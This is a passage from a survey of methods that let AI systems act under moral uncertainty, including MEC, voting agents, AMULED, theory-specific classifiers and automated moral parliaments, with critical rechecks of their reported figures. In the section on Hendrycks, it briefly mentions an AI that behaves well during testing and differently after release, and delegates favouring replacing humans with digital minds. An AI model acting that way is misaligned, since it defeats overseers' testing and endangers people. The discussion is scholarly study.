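Some of these sources estimate how likely a theory is to be true, while others measure how popular it is. A theory can be popular but badly supported by argument, or the reverse. Suppose 70% of an adviser's users hold the honesty theory, but the best assessment of the arguments supports a credence of only 0.3. MEC then recommends silence if the weights are probabilities of truth, but telling him everything if they are proportional to the number of people who hold each view. A new theory that nobody yet holds could deserve some credence, but it would get no weight if weights depended on the number of supporters.

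Political philosophers have a third standard, the principle of public justification, under which the state may act only in ways that it can justify to all reasonable people. This standard does not weight views by how many people hold them. Barrett and Schmidt, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, compare it with the literature on moral uncertainty. Someone who is morally uncertain considers which views are plausible to her, while someone who wants public justification considers what people who reasonably disagree with her could accept. If 5% of citizens have a reasonable objection to a law, the principle counts against that law, even if a lawmaker has only a 1% credence in the objectors' moral view and MEC would favour passing it.

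Barrett and Schmidt ask whether moral uncertainty supports public justification anyway. They conclude that it gives institutions a strong reason to justify laws to everyone, but that very high moral stakes can override this reason. Their argument is about law, whereas the daughter is free to ignore advice. It applies better to an AI system that makes decisions for a whole institution, such as a hospital, than to one that helps a single person think.

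There may also be no true moral theory to be uncertain about. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, argues that people who are confident in moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, can't comfortably also be morally uncertain. He proposes replacing the single idea of moral uncertainty with more precise ones. For example, a person might be unsure what she would value after ideal reflection, or her values might be incomplete. A weight of 0.6 is a prediction about her future judgment in the first case, but in the second there is nothing to predict, and the weight expresses how much influence she wants a value to have.

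A similar question arose about the Moral Parliament Tool, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities built so people could try this kind of reasoning. Users set how much weight each moral worldview gets and choose a rule for combining the worldviews' judgments. One commenter thought the developers undersold the tool by presenting it as a response to moral uncertainty. If there are no moral facts, a person could know every relevant consideration and still be undecided, and a parliament might help her then too. The developers agreed, and said they had taken the language of uncertainty from the literature they built on.

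The weights affect how much the choice of rule matters, as a calculation for the Diagnosis case shows. The last column uses the Nash formula with exponents and takes each theory's worst score as the disagreement point.

| c | My Favourite Theory | MEC, equal scales | Nash bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | Say nothing | Say nothing | 3/4 ask, 1/4 say nothing |
| 0.45 | Say nothing | Ask | Ask |
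| 0.60 | Tell everything | Ask | Ask |
| 0.80 | Tell everything | Tell everything | 2/3 ask, 1/3 tell everything |

My Favourite Theory never recommends asking, and its advice switches from one extreme to the other at a credence of 0.5. MEC recommends asking at credences between 4/11 and 2/3, and Nash bargaining does so outright between 0.4 and 0.7. If every plausible source of weights gives a figure between 0.4 and 2/3, a developer who uses MEC or bargaining doesn't have to decide whose credences count in this case. If the sources range from 0.3 to 0.8, the developer has to decide both whose credences to use and which rule to apply.

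### Credences that differ between options

Most methods give a theory the same credence for every option in a decision, but Szabo and Modgil's proposal does not. They start with credences from studies that leave context out, then adjust them, option by option, for features of the actual situation. The features they discuss include

- too little time or computing power to predict consequences;
- uncertainty about distant effects;
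- a new situation that a moral rule did not anticipate, such as an ambulance that needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned;
- an extra option that makes a sacrifice admirable rather than required.

In their version of the FROBO case, the robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. FROBO has too little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so utilitarianism gets a reliability score of 0.1 for the left room. Every other reliability score is 1.

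Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences in two ways. The first multiplies each initial credence by its reliability score, which gives 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology in the left room. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.13 and 0.87. The second takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability score, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. In the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 under both methods. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust credences in either way, or that they should.

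With such credences, MEC can prefer an option that every theory ranks lower, which violates the weak Pareto principle. Szabo and Modgil prove that violations are possible for any combination of an aggregation rule and an adjustment method that meets two conditions:

- If some theory scores option A higher than some theory, possibly a different one, scores option B, then there are credences for the two options that make the rule prefer A.
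- Some context can turn the initial credences into any other set of credences.

A violation arises with two theories that both rank B above A, where one theory's score for A is higher than the other's score for B. The first condition ensures that some set of credences makes the rule rank A above B, and the second ensures that some context produces those credences. MEC meets the first condition because nearly all the credence for A can go to the theory that scores A highly, and nearly all the credence for B to the theory that scores B low. Both adjustment methods meet the second condition.

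Their worked example replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, in which people follow moral rules where they have them and calculate consequences where they don't. A rule about saving lives applies to the patient, but no rule covers the insulin. FROBO now has so little computing power that every calculation gets a reliability score of 0.1, while the rule gets 1. The multiplying method gives the following totals.

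| | Left room | Right room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but under MEC FROBO goes to the right. The original credences stay the same for the left room, because both theories are equally unreliable there. For the right room, most of the credence shifts to two-level utilitarianism, which scores both rooms higher than the other theory does.

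The same thing happens in Simpson's paradox, which Szabo and Modgil illustrate with university admissions. Suppose an easy department admits 80% of its female applicants and 70% of its male ones, while a hard department admits 30% and 20%. If 20 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men apply to the easy department, and the rest apply to the hard one, the university admits 40 women and 60 men, even though women have the higher admission rate in both departments. The departments correspond to the theories, and the shares of women and men who apply to each correspond to credences that differ between options.

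Szabo and Modgil accept that the FROBO example violates weak Pareto, but the example has a more basic problem. On an interval scale, adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores does not change the theory. Yet it raises the total for the left room to 2.8 and the total for the right room only to about 2.74, so FROBO now goes left. When credences differ between options, the advice therefore depends on where each theory's zero lies, as it does not under ordinary MEC.

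FROBO could handle the unreliable prediction without changing its credences. Whether the blockade will end soon is a factual question, so FROBO can account for the uncertainty by lowering utilitarianism's score for saving the insulin. If the score fell far enough, utilitarianism would favour the patient. Otherwise, FROBO would have no reason to override two theories that agree.

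## Systems that score options by theory and combine the scores

Researchers have built several systems that score the available options under each moral theory and combine the scores with a formula. The formula usually needs weights, but these are not always credences. Some are classifier probabilities, meaning the probability a trained model assigns to a label fitting a piece of text. Others are reliability scores, which measure how far to trust a source in a particular situation. Szabo and Modgil start from credences and adjust them for reliability, whereas some of the systems below have no credences. A weight of 0.6 could therefore be a credence, a classifier probability or a reliability score, and MEC requires credences.

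### Learning agents with a voting budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to choose the ones that earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained such agents to act on more than one moral theory. If the theories share a scale, the agent can use expected choiceworthiness as its reward. If they don't, MEC has its usual problem of depending on arbitrary units. The agent chose differently when Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied a deontological theory's penalty by ten.

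They therefore propose a principle of Proportional Say. Every theory gets the same voting budget and converts it into votes at the same rate, and the system then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence. Suppose instead that each theory's budget equals its credence, and that casting n votes uses n² of the budget. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, utilitarianism can cast √0.6, or 0.77, votes and deontology √0.4, or 0.63. If deontology splits into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, they can cast 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, votes between them, and deontology wins. Multiplying the votes by the credences after equal budgets are spent prevents a theory from gaining influence by splitting.

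Ecoffet and Lehman turn the principle into two voting rules. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning agent for each theory votes for or against every action at each step. The system takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, then reduces each agent's voting budget according to the votes it cast. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own votes. The rule does not use the product formula of the Nash bargaining solution.

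In *variance voting*, theories can't vote tactically. The system estimates Q_i(s, a), the total future choiceworthiness on theory i if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the joint policy. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

where C_i is the credence in theory i, μ_i(s) is the average of its Q values over the actions available in s, and σ_i is their typical spread. This is variance normalisation applied to a sequence of decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman show that it follows from Proportional Say, under simplifying assumptions, if votes must mirror a theory's true preferences and cost their own square. Equal budgets then require equal variances.

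### Where each voting rule failed

The tests used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people, where X varies from 1 to 10, unless the agent reaches a switch and diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. The deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes, scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

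Under Nash voting with a single decision, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X, because each theory's best strategy was to use all its votes on its favourite action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know how many people the second would endanger, theories saved votes if they assigned low stakes to the first, which made the rule somewhat sensitive to stakes.

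Variance voting was sensitive to stakes even in a single trolley problem. Variance normalisation removes differences in stakes when it covers only one choice between two options, but Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so a large X still counts for more than a small one. In a simplified calculation where X is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10, the typical utilitarian gap is about 5.2 and the deontological gap is always 1. The agent then needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.84 to divert the trolley when X is 2, but only above 0.37 when X is 10.

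Another grid world added a compromise:

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose to divert the trolley, because the theory with even slightly more credence could determine the choice. Bostrom's imagined lottery was meant to prevent the same kind of majority control. The voting agents sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman trained them without a fixed opponent to plan against.

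Under variance voting, the system diverted the trolley whenever the credences were fairly close. With X = 5, for example, both columns have a standard deviation of 1.7, so the scores need no rescaling if the system considers this decision alone. Diverting then has the highest total for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75.

However, variance voting failed when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. It is never the best option under either theory, but adding it to the original trolley problem made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. By the same simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley when X = 5 rises from about 0.57 to 0.89. The invented recovery had the same effect in the Diagnosis case. Nash voting was unaffected.

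Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured doomsday. They doubt that any rule can avoid every such failure, because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem implies that a voting rule that has no dictator and doesn't use chance must sometimes choose an option that every voter ranks below another, or let an irrelevant option change the result.

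Choosing between theories at random can be risky for an agent that acts repeatedly. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 recommended shutting down the internet and the agent held a new lottery at every step, there would be a 63% chance of a shutdown within 1,000 steps.

Sequences of actions create another problem. In one grid world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Lying is wrong under deontology, and it has no value under utilitarianism unless the push follows. With a standard learning method, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which served neither theory. The method estimated the value of lying as if utilitarianism would also choose the next action, even though deontology would outvote it. Variance voting avoids this "illusion of control" by learning from the action that the joint policy actually takes next.

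The weights in these experiments are real credences, which a designer would set from personal judgment or a survey of the people affected. The agents learned to act under many credences, so a designer could change the weights without retraining. The experiments tested whether each rule behaved reasonably on invented scores, not whether it gave good advice or agreed with human labels. Each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable policy, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman reported the result that looked closest to an equilibrium.

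### Five perspectives combined into a reward

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the theories' scores by hand. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, used a language model instead. Their system, AMULED, works as follows:

1. An agent learns its main task with no moral guidance.
2. The system describes the agent's situation in words and sends the description to a language model five times. Each prompt assigns a credence of 1 to one perspective and 0 to the others. The perspectives are consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics (which stresses relationships and empathy) and social justice.
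3. Each time, the model reasons about the situation and divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions.
4. The system measures how far each perspective's beliefs differ from those of the others and gives less weight to perspectives that disagree more. It also gives more weight to perspectives that spread their belief widely.
5. It takes the weighted average of the five sets of beliefs and combines five copies of that average using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence from several sources.
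6. The final figure for an action becomes the agent's reward for taking it. A penalty discourages the agent from straying too far from what it learned in step 1.

The weight of perspective i is proportional to

(1 / D_i) × e^H_i

where D_i is its average divergence from the other perspectives. H_i is the entropy of its own beliefs, which is 0 if it puts all its belief in one action and highest if it spreads its belief evenly. The divergence between two perspectives is the entropy of their averaged beliefs minus the average of their separate entropies, so it is 0 when they agree exactly.

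Step 5 then increases any lead. Each perspective's beliefs are about single actions, so combining five copies amounts to raising each averaged belief to the fifth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. An average of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.88 to 0.12, so a narrow preference can produce a large difference in reward.

### Finding milk and rescuing grandmothers

In one of the two test tasks, a robot starts in one corner of an 8 by 8 grid and must reach some milk in the opposite corner as quickly as possible. Five crying babies and six sleeping babies are also on the grid. The robot soothes a crying baby by entering its square but wakes a sleeping one, so it should visit as many crying babies and as few sleeping ones as it can. There are 3,432 shortest routes to the milk.

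Dubey and colleagues compared AMULED with three baselines:

- an agent trained only to reach the milk;
- an agent with a handwritten reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one;
- an agent trained on "human" feedback, which came from simulated players following ethical rules rather than from people.

The agent with the handwritten reward did best. AMULED behaved almost perfectly and did better than the agent with simulated human feedback, but it did not consistently find an ideal route.

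Dubey and colleagues trace this to the language model's spatial reasoning. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking the baby would go against its moral goals, then moved right anyway to get closer to the milk. Moving up would have brought it just as close without waking anyone. GPT-4o, the best OpenAI model the team could use at the time, handled the layout better with a similar prompt. Newer models have since replaced both, but the example shows that a model reasoning from a moral perspective can identify the right consideration and still support the wrong action.

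The other task is a simulated drive of 300 time steps on a five-lane road. The agent's main aim is to avoid collisions, but it should also change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic by driving through their position. Here the handwritten reward worked badly. It gave 400 points for each rescue and 20 for staying in lane, and the agent rescued many grandmothers but with excessive lane changes and collisions. The agent with simulated human feedback rescued about 10 on average, with around four collisions. AMULED's rescues fell between those of the other two agents, and it balanced rescues and safe driving better. It still had more collisions than the agent trained only to avoid them.

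In further comparisons, Dubey and colleagues ran each version for 50 episodes.

| What they changed | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| One perspective instead of five | Care ethics came closest to the intended treatment of crying babies. Consequentialism favoured inaction on the road, with fewer rescues and fewer lane changes. |
| A prompt to act as a "moral agent", with no theories | The robot woke more sleeping babies and soothed fewer crying ones. |
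| A majority vote, the average belief or the highest belief as the combining rule | AMULED's own rule did best on most of the moral sub-goals, but not on lane changes. |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) or Mistral NeMo as the language model | GPT-4o-mini did best overall. The larger Llama model drove well but did not reliably reach the milk. |

These tests measured success on goals that the researchers took from earlier work. Dubey and colleagues did not ask people whether the decisions were good, and they leave user testing and expert ratings to future studies. They recommend the system only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

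### When disagreement lowers a theory's weight

AMULED's weights are reliability scores that it recalculates for each situation. Dubey and colleagues took the method from work on combining data from several sensors. If four thermometers show 20°C and a fifth shows 45°C, the fifth is probably faulty. But a moral theory that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily faulty, because theories are supposed to disagree in some cases.

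In a made-up version of the Diagnosis case with only two options, duty and virtue perspectives both slightly favour telling the father everything, while a welfare perspective strongly favours saying nothing.

| Perspective | Belief in telling | Belief in silence | Credence | AMULED's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.425 |
| Virtue | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.425 |
| Welfare | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.150 |

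Silence scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.40 if credences determine the weights and by 0.57 to 0.43 if the three perspectives have equal weight.

AMULED does not use the credences. It weights each perspective by the inverse of its average divergence from the other two. Duty and virtue agree exactly, so if each diverges from welfare by d, their average divergences are d/2 and welfare's is d. This gives weights of 0.4 for duty, 0.4 for virtue and 0.2 for welfare, whatever the size of d. The entropy adjustment then lowers welfare's weight to 0.15 because that perspective is more certain. Telling the father everything now leads by 0.525 to 0.475, and the last step widens this to 0.57 to 0.43. The method reverses the recommendation by reducing the weight of welfare, the theory with the highest credence, from 0.4 to 0.15.

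The effect is stronger with more perspectives. If four of AMULED's five perspectives agree exactly and the fifth disagrees, the weights before the entropy adjustment are in the ratio 4:4:4:4:1. The dissenting perspective then has about 6% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting.

The result also depends on how one divides the theories. With only the duty and welfare perspectives, the weighted average would favour silence by 0.61 to 0.39. Adding a virtue perspective that has the same beliefs as the duty perspective changes the result to telling.

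Reducing the weight of outliers could still be useful when the disagreement comes from a mistake. If GPT-4o-mini misread the grid for one perspective but not for the other four, the method would reduce the effect of that error. But all five perspectives come from the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. If the model misread the grid in the same way for four perspectives, the method would reduce the weight of the one based on a correct reading. A developer could avoid both problems by checking the facts separately and using credences to weight the moral theories.

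### Classifiers trained on separate theories

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, applied MEC to three text classifiers, models that assign labels or scores to text. They trained three copies of a language model called DeBERTa-v3 on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue sections of ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios labelled by crowdworkers. Each copy scores an action differently:

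- The utilitarian model produces a single number.
- The deontological model produces the probability that the action is permissible for a human being.
- The virtue model finds the character trait that best fits the action, out of 695, and uses a number for how positive or negative that trait is.

The system divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, then adds them up, giving each theory equal credence. Takeshita and colleagues base the equal credences on a survey of philosophers in which 32% supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

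The weights in this system are credences, but the deontological scores are a classifier's probabilities that an action is wrong, which don't measure how wrong it is or how likely deontology is to be true. A classifier might assign a 97% probability to stealing a pencil being wrong but, because of unfamiliar wording, only 93% to an act described as torture. If an adviser treated these figures as choiceworthiness, the theft would count as slightly worse than the torture. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that a probability is not choiceworthiness, and suggest that one could use it only to sort actions into right and wrong. That would prevent this error but discard any information about how serious a wrong is.

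They tested the system on the commonsense morality section of ETHICS. The combined system agreed with 82.3% of the labels, compared with 76.5% for the utilitarian model, 71.5% for the deontological model and 77.1% for the virtue model. Combining imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy on any task, so this improvement doesn't show that moral uncertainty calls for MEC. If these three models made independent errors, a simple majority vote would agree with about 84% of the labels.

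In a second test, three philosophy PhD students judged the system's rankings of pairs of actions. They agreed with it on 14 of the 16 pairs they could assess, one more than with Delphi, a model trained on everyday moral judgments. Each comparison involved only two options, so the normalised system followed the majority of the theories, and the test could not show whether it responds sensibly to stakes.

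Takeshita and colleagues also asked the students whether the two systems would be useful as moral advisers. All three said that neither would help an expert. Two thought that neither would help a non-expert, while one preferred the MEC system because it refers to several positions. Their main complaint was that neither system gives reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts of the three theories to serve as a kind of explanation, but a list of verdicts doesn't explain why each theory yields its verdict. The students were judging the quality of the advice, but three are too few to settle the matter.

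The theories were also only roughly represented. For the utilitarian section of ETHICS, crowdworkers judged the wellbeing of the person in the scenario, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. The tests included no moral dilemmas, where the choice of combining rule matters most.

### Weights that describe how a case is argued

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, represent each moral case by three weights that add up to 1: α for consequentialism, β for virtue ethics and γ for deontology. They call the space of possible weights a normative ethics simplex, which can be drawn as a triangle with one theory at each corner. A case near the centre involves all three theories.

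DeepSeek V3, a language model, generates these weights for each case to show how closely the case fits each theory. They resemble credences but don't measure how likely a theory is to be true. Suppose the daughter in the Diagnosis case wrote an account that was mostly about her duty to be honest. A γ of 0.7 would reflect how closely her account fits deontology. It would not mean that deontology has a 70% chance of being true, or that she should tell her father everything.

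The team assembled 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 sub-theories, such as act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and Stoic virtue ethics. Most of the source material came from accounts people had posted on online forums. Where the team could not find enough examples of a sub-theory, it used DeepSeek to write more. Classifiers then predicted each case's sub-theory from its text, the three weights, and details such as the severity of the consequences.

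The system predicted the labelled sub-theory in 88.89% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 85.56% without the three weights and related measures, to 81.11% without the contextual details and to 77.78% with the text alone. These figures are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases, a fifth of the total. If the test set was that size, the system got only three more cases wrong without the weights and related measures. DeepSeek wrote some of the cases and also supplied the weights, so the system may partly be detecting how DeepSeek represents each theory.

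The accuracy figure measures agreement with labels for which theory a case illustrates, so a system could score 100% without determining what anyone should do. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the framework only selects the best-fitting theory and doesn't resolve conflicts between theories.

Aijaz and colleagues also wanted to measure how far several theories apply to the same case. The system most often confused related views, such as Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics, and never confused divine command theory with anything else. It gave its top answer a probability above 70% in only about 15% of cases, and its top answer was more often right when that probability was higher. They suggest passing uncertain cases to people.

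That could be useful, but uncertainty about a label isn't the same as moral conflict. The classifier could split its probability between two sub-theories that recommend the same action. It could also give a case a high probability of being deontological when a utilitarian would strongly object to the outcome. The measured uncertainty also depends partly on a setting that controls how strongly the classifier favours its top answer. The team reduced the average entropy of the predictions from 1.66 to 0.61 by adjusting this setting, without changing the cases.

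### Looking back from each possible outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses hypothetical retrospection instead of a weighted sum of theories. In this procedure, proposed by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

For every plan and every outcome it could have, the planner creates an argument that the plan was right. A moral theory attacks the argument if another plan could have led to a better outcome on that theory and also had better prospects when the decision was made. A plan's non-acceptability is

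N(plan) = Σ P(h) × A(h)

where P(h) is the probability of outcome h and A(h) is the number of attacks on the plan from that outcome. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total.

The main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. One plan is to wait two hours for his next delivery, which gives him a 16% chance of surviving. Another is to steal the insulin now, which gives a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. A utilitarian who counts each death as −10 gives stealing an expected score of −5 and waiting a score of −8.4.

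If Hal waits and dies, utilitarianism attacks his plan, because stealing had better prospects and could have saved both people. If he steals and somebody dies, utilitarianism does not attack his plan, because stealing still had the better prospects. A theory that forbids all stealing attacks the theft whatever happens. When each theory is limited to one attack per outcome, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1, so Hal should wait.

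The theories have ranks rather than credences. When a theory prefers a plan, it blocks attacks on that plan from lower-ranked theories, while theories of equal rank can all attack. If utilitarianism ranks above the ban on stealing, Hal should steal, and if the ban ranks higher, he should wait. Kolker and colleagues leave the ranking to stakeholders such as owners, regulators and the people affected. Ranking avoids converting one theory's scores into another's, but it can't distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.9. The total also ignores the size of each loss, so missing a slightly better outcome counts as much as missing a far better one.

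Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version of the case, in which Hal could also be caught or leave money for the insulin. When Hal's and Carla's interests had equal rank, the chosen plan had expected scores of −8.93 for Hal and −1.10 for Carla. Giving Carla's interests priority changed these to −10.21 and 0. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at equal rank did not prevent the theft but raised the plan's non-acceptability from 0.109 to 0.237. The planner took less than a tenth of a second in each case. The experiment shows that the method can be computed and that its choices depend on the ranking, but Kolker and colleagues did not compare those choices with human labels or anyone's judgment of good advice.

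## Language-model delegates that argue and vote

A weighted sum of scores leaves out the discussion among a moral parliament's delegates. Language models could supply it, because a developer can prompt one copy to argue as a utilitarian and another as a Kantian. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety discussed an automated moral parliament as an objective for steering powerful AI agents.

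Hendrycks wanted to prevent an AI from pursuing one value so effectively that it sacrificed everything else people care about. He also wanted to prevent it from locking in the moral mistakes of its time. If advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, it would have locked in that era's racism and sexism. An AI that followed the decisions of a simulated parliament would not commit itself to a single value system.

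In his example, utilitarianism has a credence of 40%, and Kantianism and virtue ethics have 30% each. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with digital minds that use resources more efficiently. The Kantian delegates strongly oppose this but don't care whether people live well. The two groups could agree that the AI will leave humanity in place and maximise human wellbeing, which would be better for us than letting either group decide alone.

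Whether the utilitarians would accept the deal depends on the voting rule and on how much they want to replace humanity. Hendrycks describes delegates who negotiate and vote, but he does not mention Bostrom's imagined lottery. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, and the other two groups backed different alternatives, the utilitarians could win by 40 votes to 30 and 30 without a deal. If they believed the lottery would decide the outcome, they would expect a 40% chance of replacing humanity without a deal. Utilitarians who saw no value in the other groups' favourites would then accept the deal only if maximising human wellbeing was worth at least 40% as much to them as replacing humanity.

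Hendrycks acknowledges that a moral parliament wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, but he thinks it would probably make catastrophes less likely when combined with other safeguards. The other safeguards are necessary partly because an AI could behave well during testing and differently after its release, whatever objective people had given it.

### Delegates that edit one another's answers

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) turns the idea of a moral parliament into a procedure for answering questions. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that writes answers, a modifier that edits them and an evaluator that scores them.

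1. Each generator writes an answer that fits its own theory.
2. The answers move round a circle. Each modifier rewrites the answer it receives to suit its own theory better, while trying to keep it acceptable to the others.
3. The answers keep moving until every delegate has modified every answer except its own. With three theories, this takes two rounds.
4. Each evaluator scores every finished answer from 0 (totally misaligned with its theory) to 1 (totally aligned).
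5. The system multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and selects the answer with the highest total.

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian replaces these with shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The deontologist can then influence this answer only through the score it gives at the end.

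The plan is to train the modifiers by reinforcement learning. A modifier would earn reward for versions that fit its own theory and for versions that score well across all the theories combined. It would also get a bonus when its version had the highest total after a round, but only if its own evaluator scored that version above a threshold. The threshold is meant to stop a modifier from winning with a version that scores well on the other theories but poorly on its own.

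Ouwerx and colleagues foresee ways training could go wrong. A modifier with complete freedom might delete the answer and write a new one. If it could only add text, it might contradict what came before. It might also add a sentence calling the previous answer immoral and recommending its own preferred answer.

### A weighted sum at the end

Although the delegates edit one another's answers, the last step is a form of MEC. In the Diagnosis case, dividing the original scores by 10 puts them on the required scale, and the option of asking the father wins with a total of 0.66.

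A modifier might produce a gentler way of telling him everything, with scores of 1.0 on honesty and 0.2 on welfare. Its total would be 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it would beat asking. In bargaining, the welfare theory's delegates would reject this option because they could expect at least 0.4 from the lottery, but in an Automated Parliament they cannot refuse it.

The scale from 0 to 1 also imposes a comparison between theories, because it makes a totally misaligned answer equally bad on every theory and a totally aligned one equally good. Like other limits on stakes, this can hide differences between theories. In examples they scored by hand, Ouwerx and colleagues give 0 for utilitarianism to the answer that people should always keep their promises, even if something more important comes up. They give the same score to the answer that nobody should sacrifice one life to save five,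 although a utilitarian would normally think this mistake far worse.

When Ouwerx and colleagues set out their aims, they describe delegates who debate, vote and believe in proportional chances voting, but their procedure includes no vote or lottery.

### What the test measured

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example answers to moral questions, each scored by hand for its fit with deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers on the same three theories. Each model's loss is the sum of the squared differences between its 60 scores and the hand-chosen scores, so lower is better. The baseline was the same models without the examples. Ouwerx and colleagues describe it as giving one score for all three theories.

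| Model | Loss, parliament's evaluators | Loss, baseline | Reported improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 2.98 | 4.60 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 3.39 | 12.23 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 10.6 | 64.3% |

The average improvement is 57.3%. This is not evidence about negotiation, because the test did not involve generators writing answers or modifiers changing them.

It is also weak evidence about the evaluators. The baseline gave each answer a single score, which cannot match three hand-picked scores that differ. Even if it had given each answer the average of its three correct scores, its loss would have been about 2.77. The evaluators could score each theory differently and had 40 examples of how the researchers scored. An evaluator that ignored the new answers and always gave each theory's average score from those examples (about 0.76 for deontology, 0.53 for utilitarianism and 0.80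 for virtue ethics) would have had a loss of 3.86, only slightly worse than ChatGPT's 3.78.

The baseline figures are also uncertain. The appendix lists three baseline scores for each answer rather than one, and recalculating the losses from them gives about 5.00 for Claude, 12.18 for Bard and 5.28 for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT loss is half the reported figure, and using it would cut ChatGPT's improvement from 64% to 28% and the average improvement to 47%. If the baseline did give three scores, it was not limited to a single score, but it still had no examples to learn from.

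Ouwerx and colleagues propose later tests that compare the whole parliament with My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. They think MEC may be too hard to automate, but their evaluators already supply what a simple version needs. A developer could apply the weighted sum to the generators' answers before any modifier changes them, then compare the winner with the full procedure's answer.

### A panel that votes on ventilators

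The debate in ADEPT is closer to a conversation. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model play six personas on a panel debating which patients should get a limited number of ventilators. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another and then voted by secret ballot on four policies.

Zohny ran two panels that differed in only two members. One included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other replaced them with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser. Both panels favoured allocating ventilators by a lottery weighted for clinical need and fairness, without taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

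The new members still affected the debate and the votes. The second panel paid more attention to legal risk, public trust and moral injury (the distress of having to act against one's conscience). The nurse and the consequentialist moved from the first of the four policies to the second, and the virtue ethicist moved from the second to the third. According to the paper's abstract, four continuing members changed position, but the recorded votes show only these three.

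The changes might have come from the new members' arguments, but Zohny ran each panel only once, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If each of the four continuing personas had a 40% chance of voting differently when Zohny reran the first panel, three or more of them would change their votes about 18% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, so Zohny would need to run each panel many times to separate the effect of the new members from ordinary variation.

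Each of the six personas has one vote, which is equivalent to giving each a credence of one sixth. Replacing two of them therefore moves a third of the votes to different views. That would be reasonable if someone's credences had changed by that much, but in ADEPT the change comes from choosing which personas to include. It is also unclear what a credence in the nurse would mean, since a nurse brings experience and professional duties rather than a complete moral theory.

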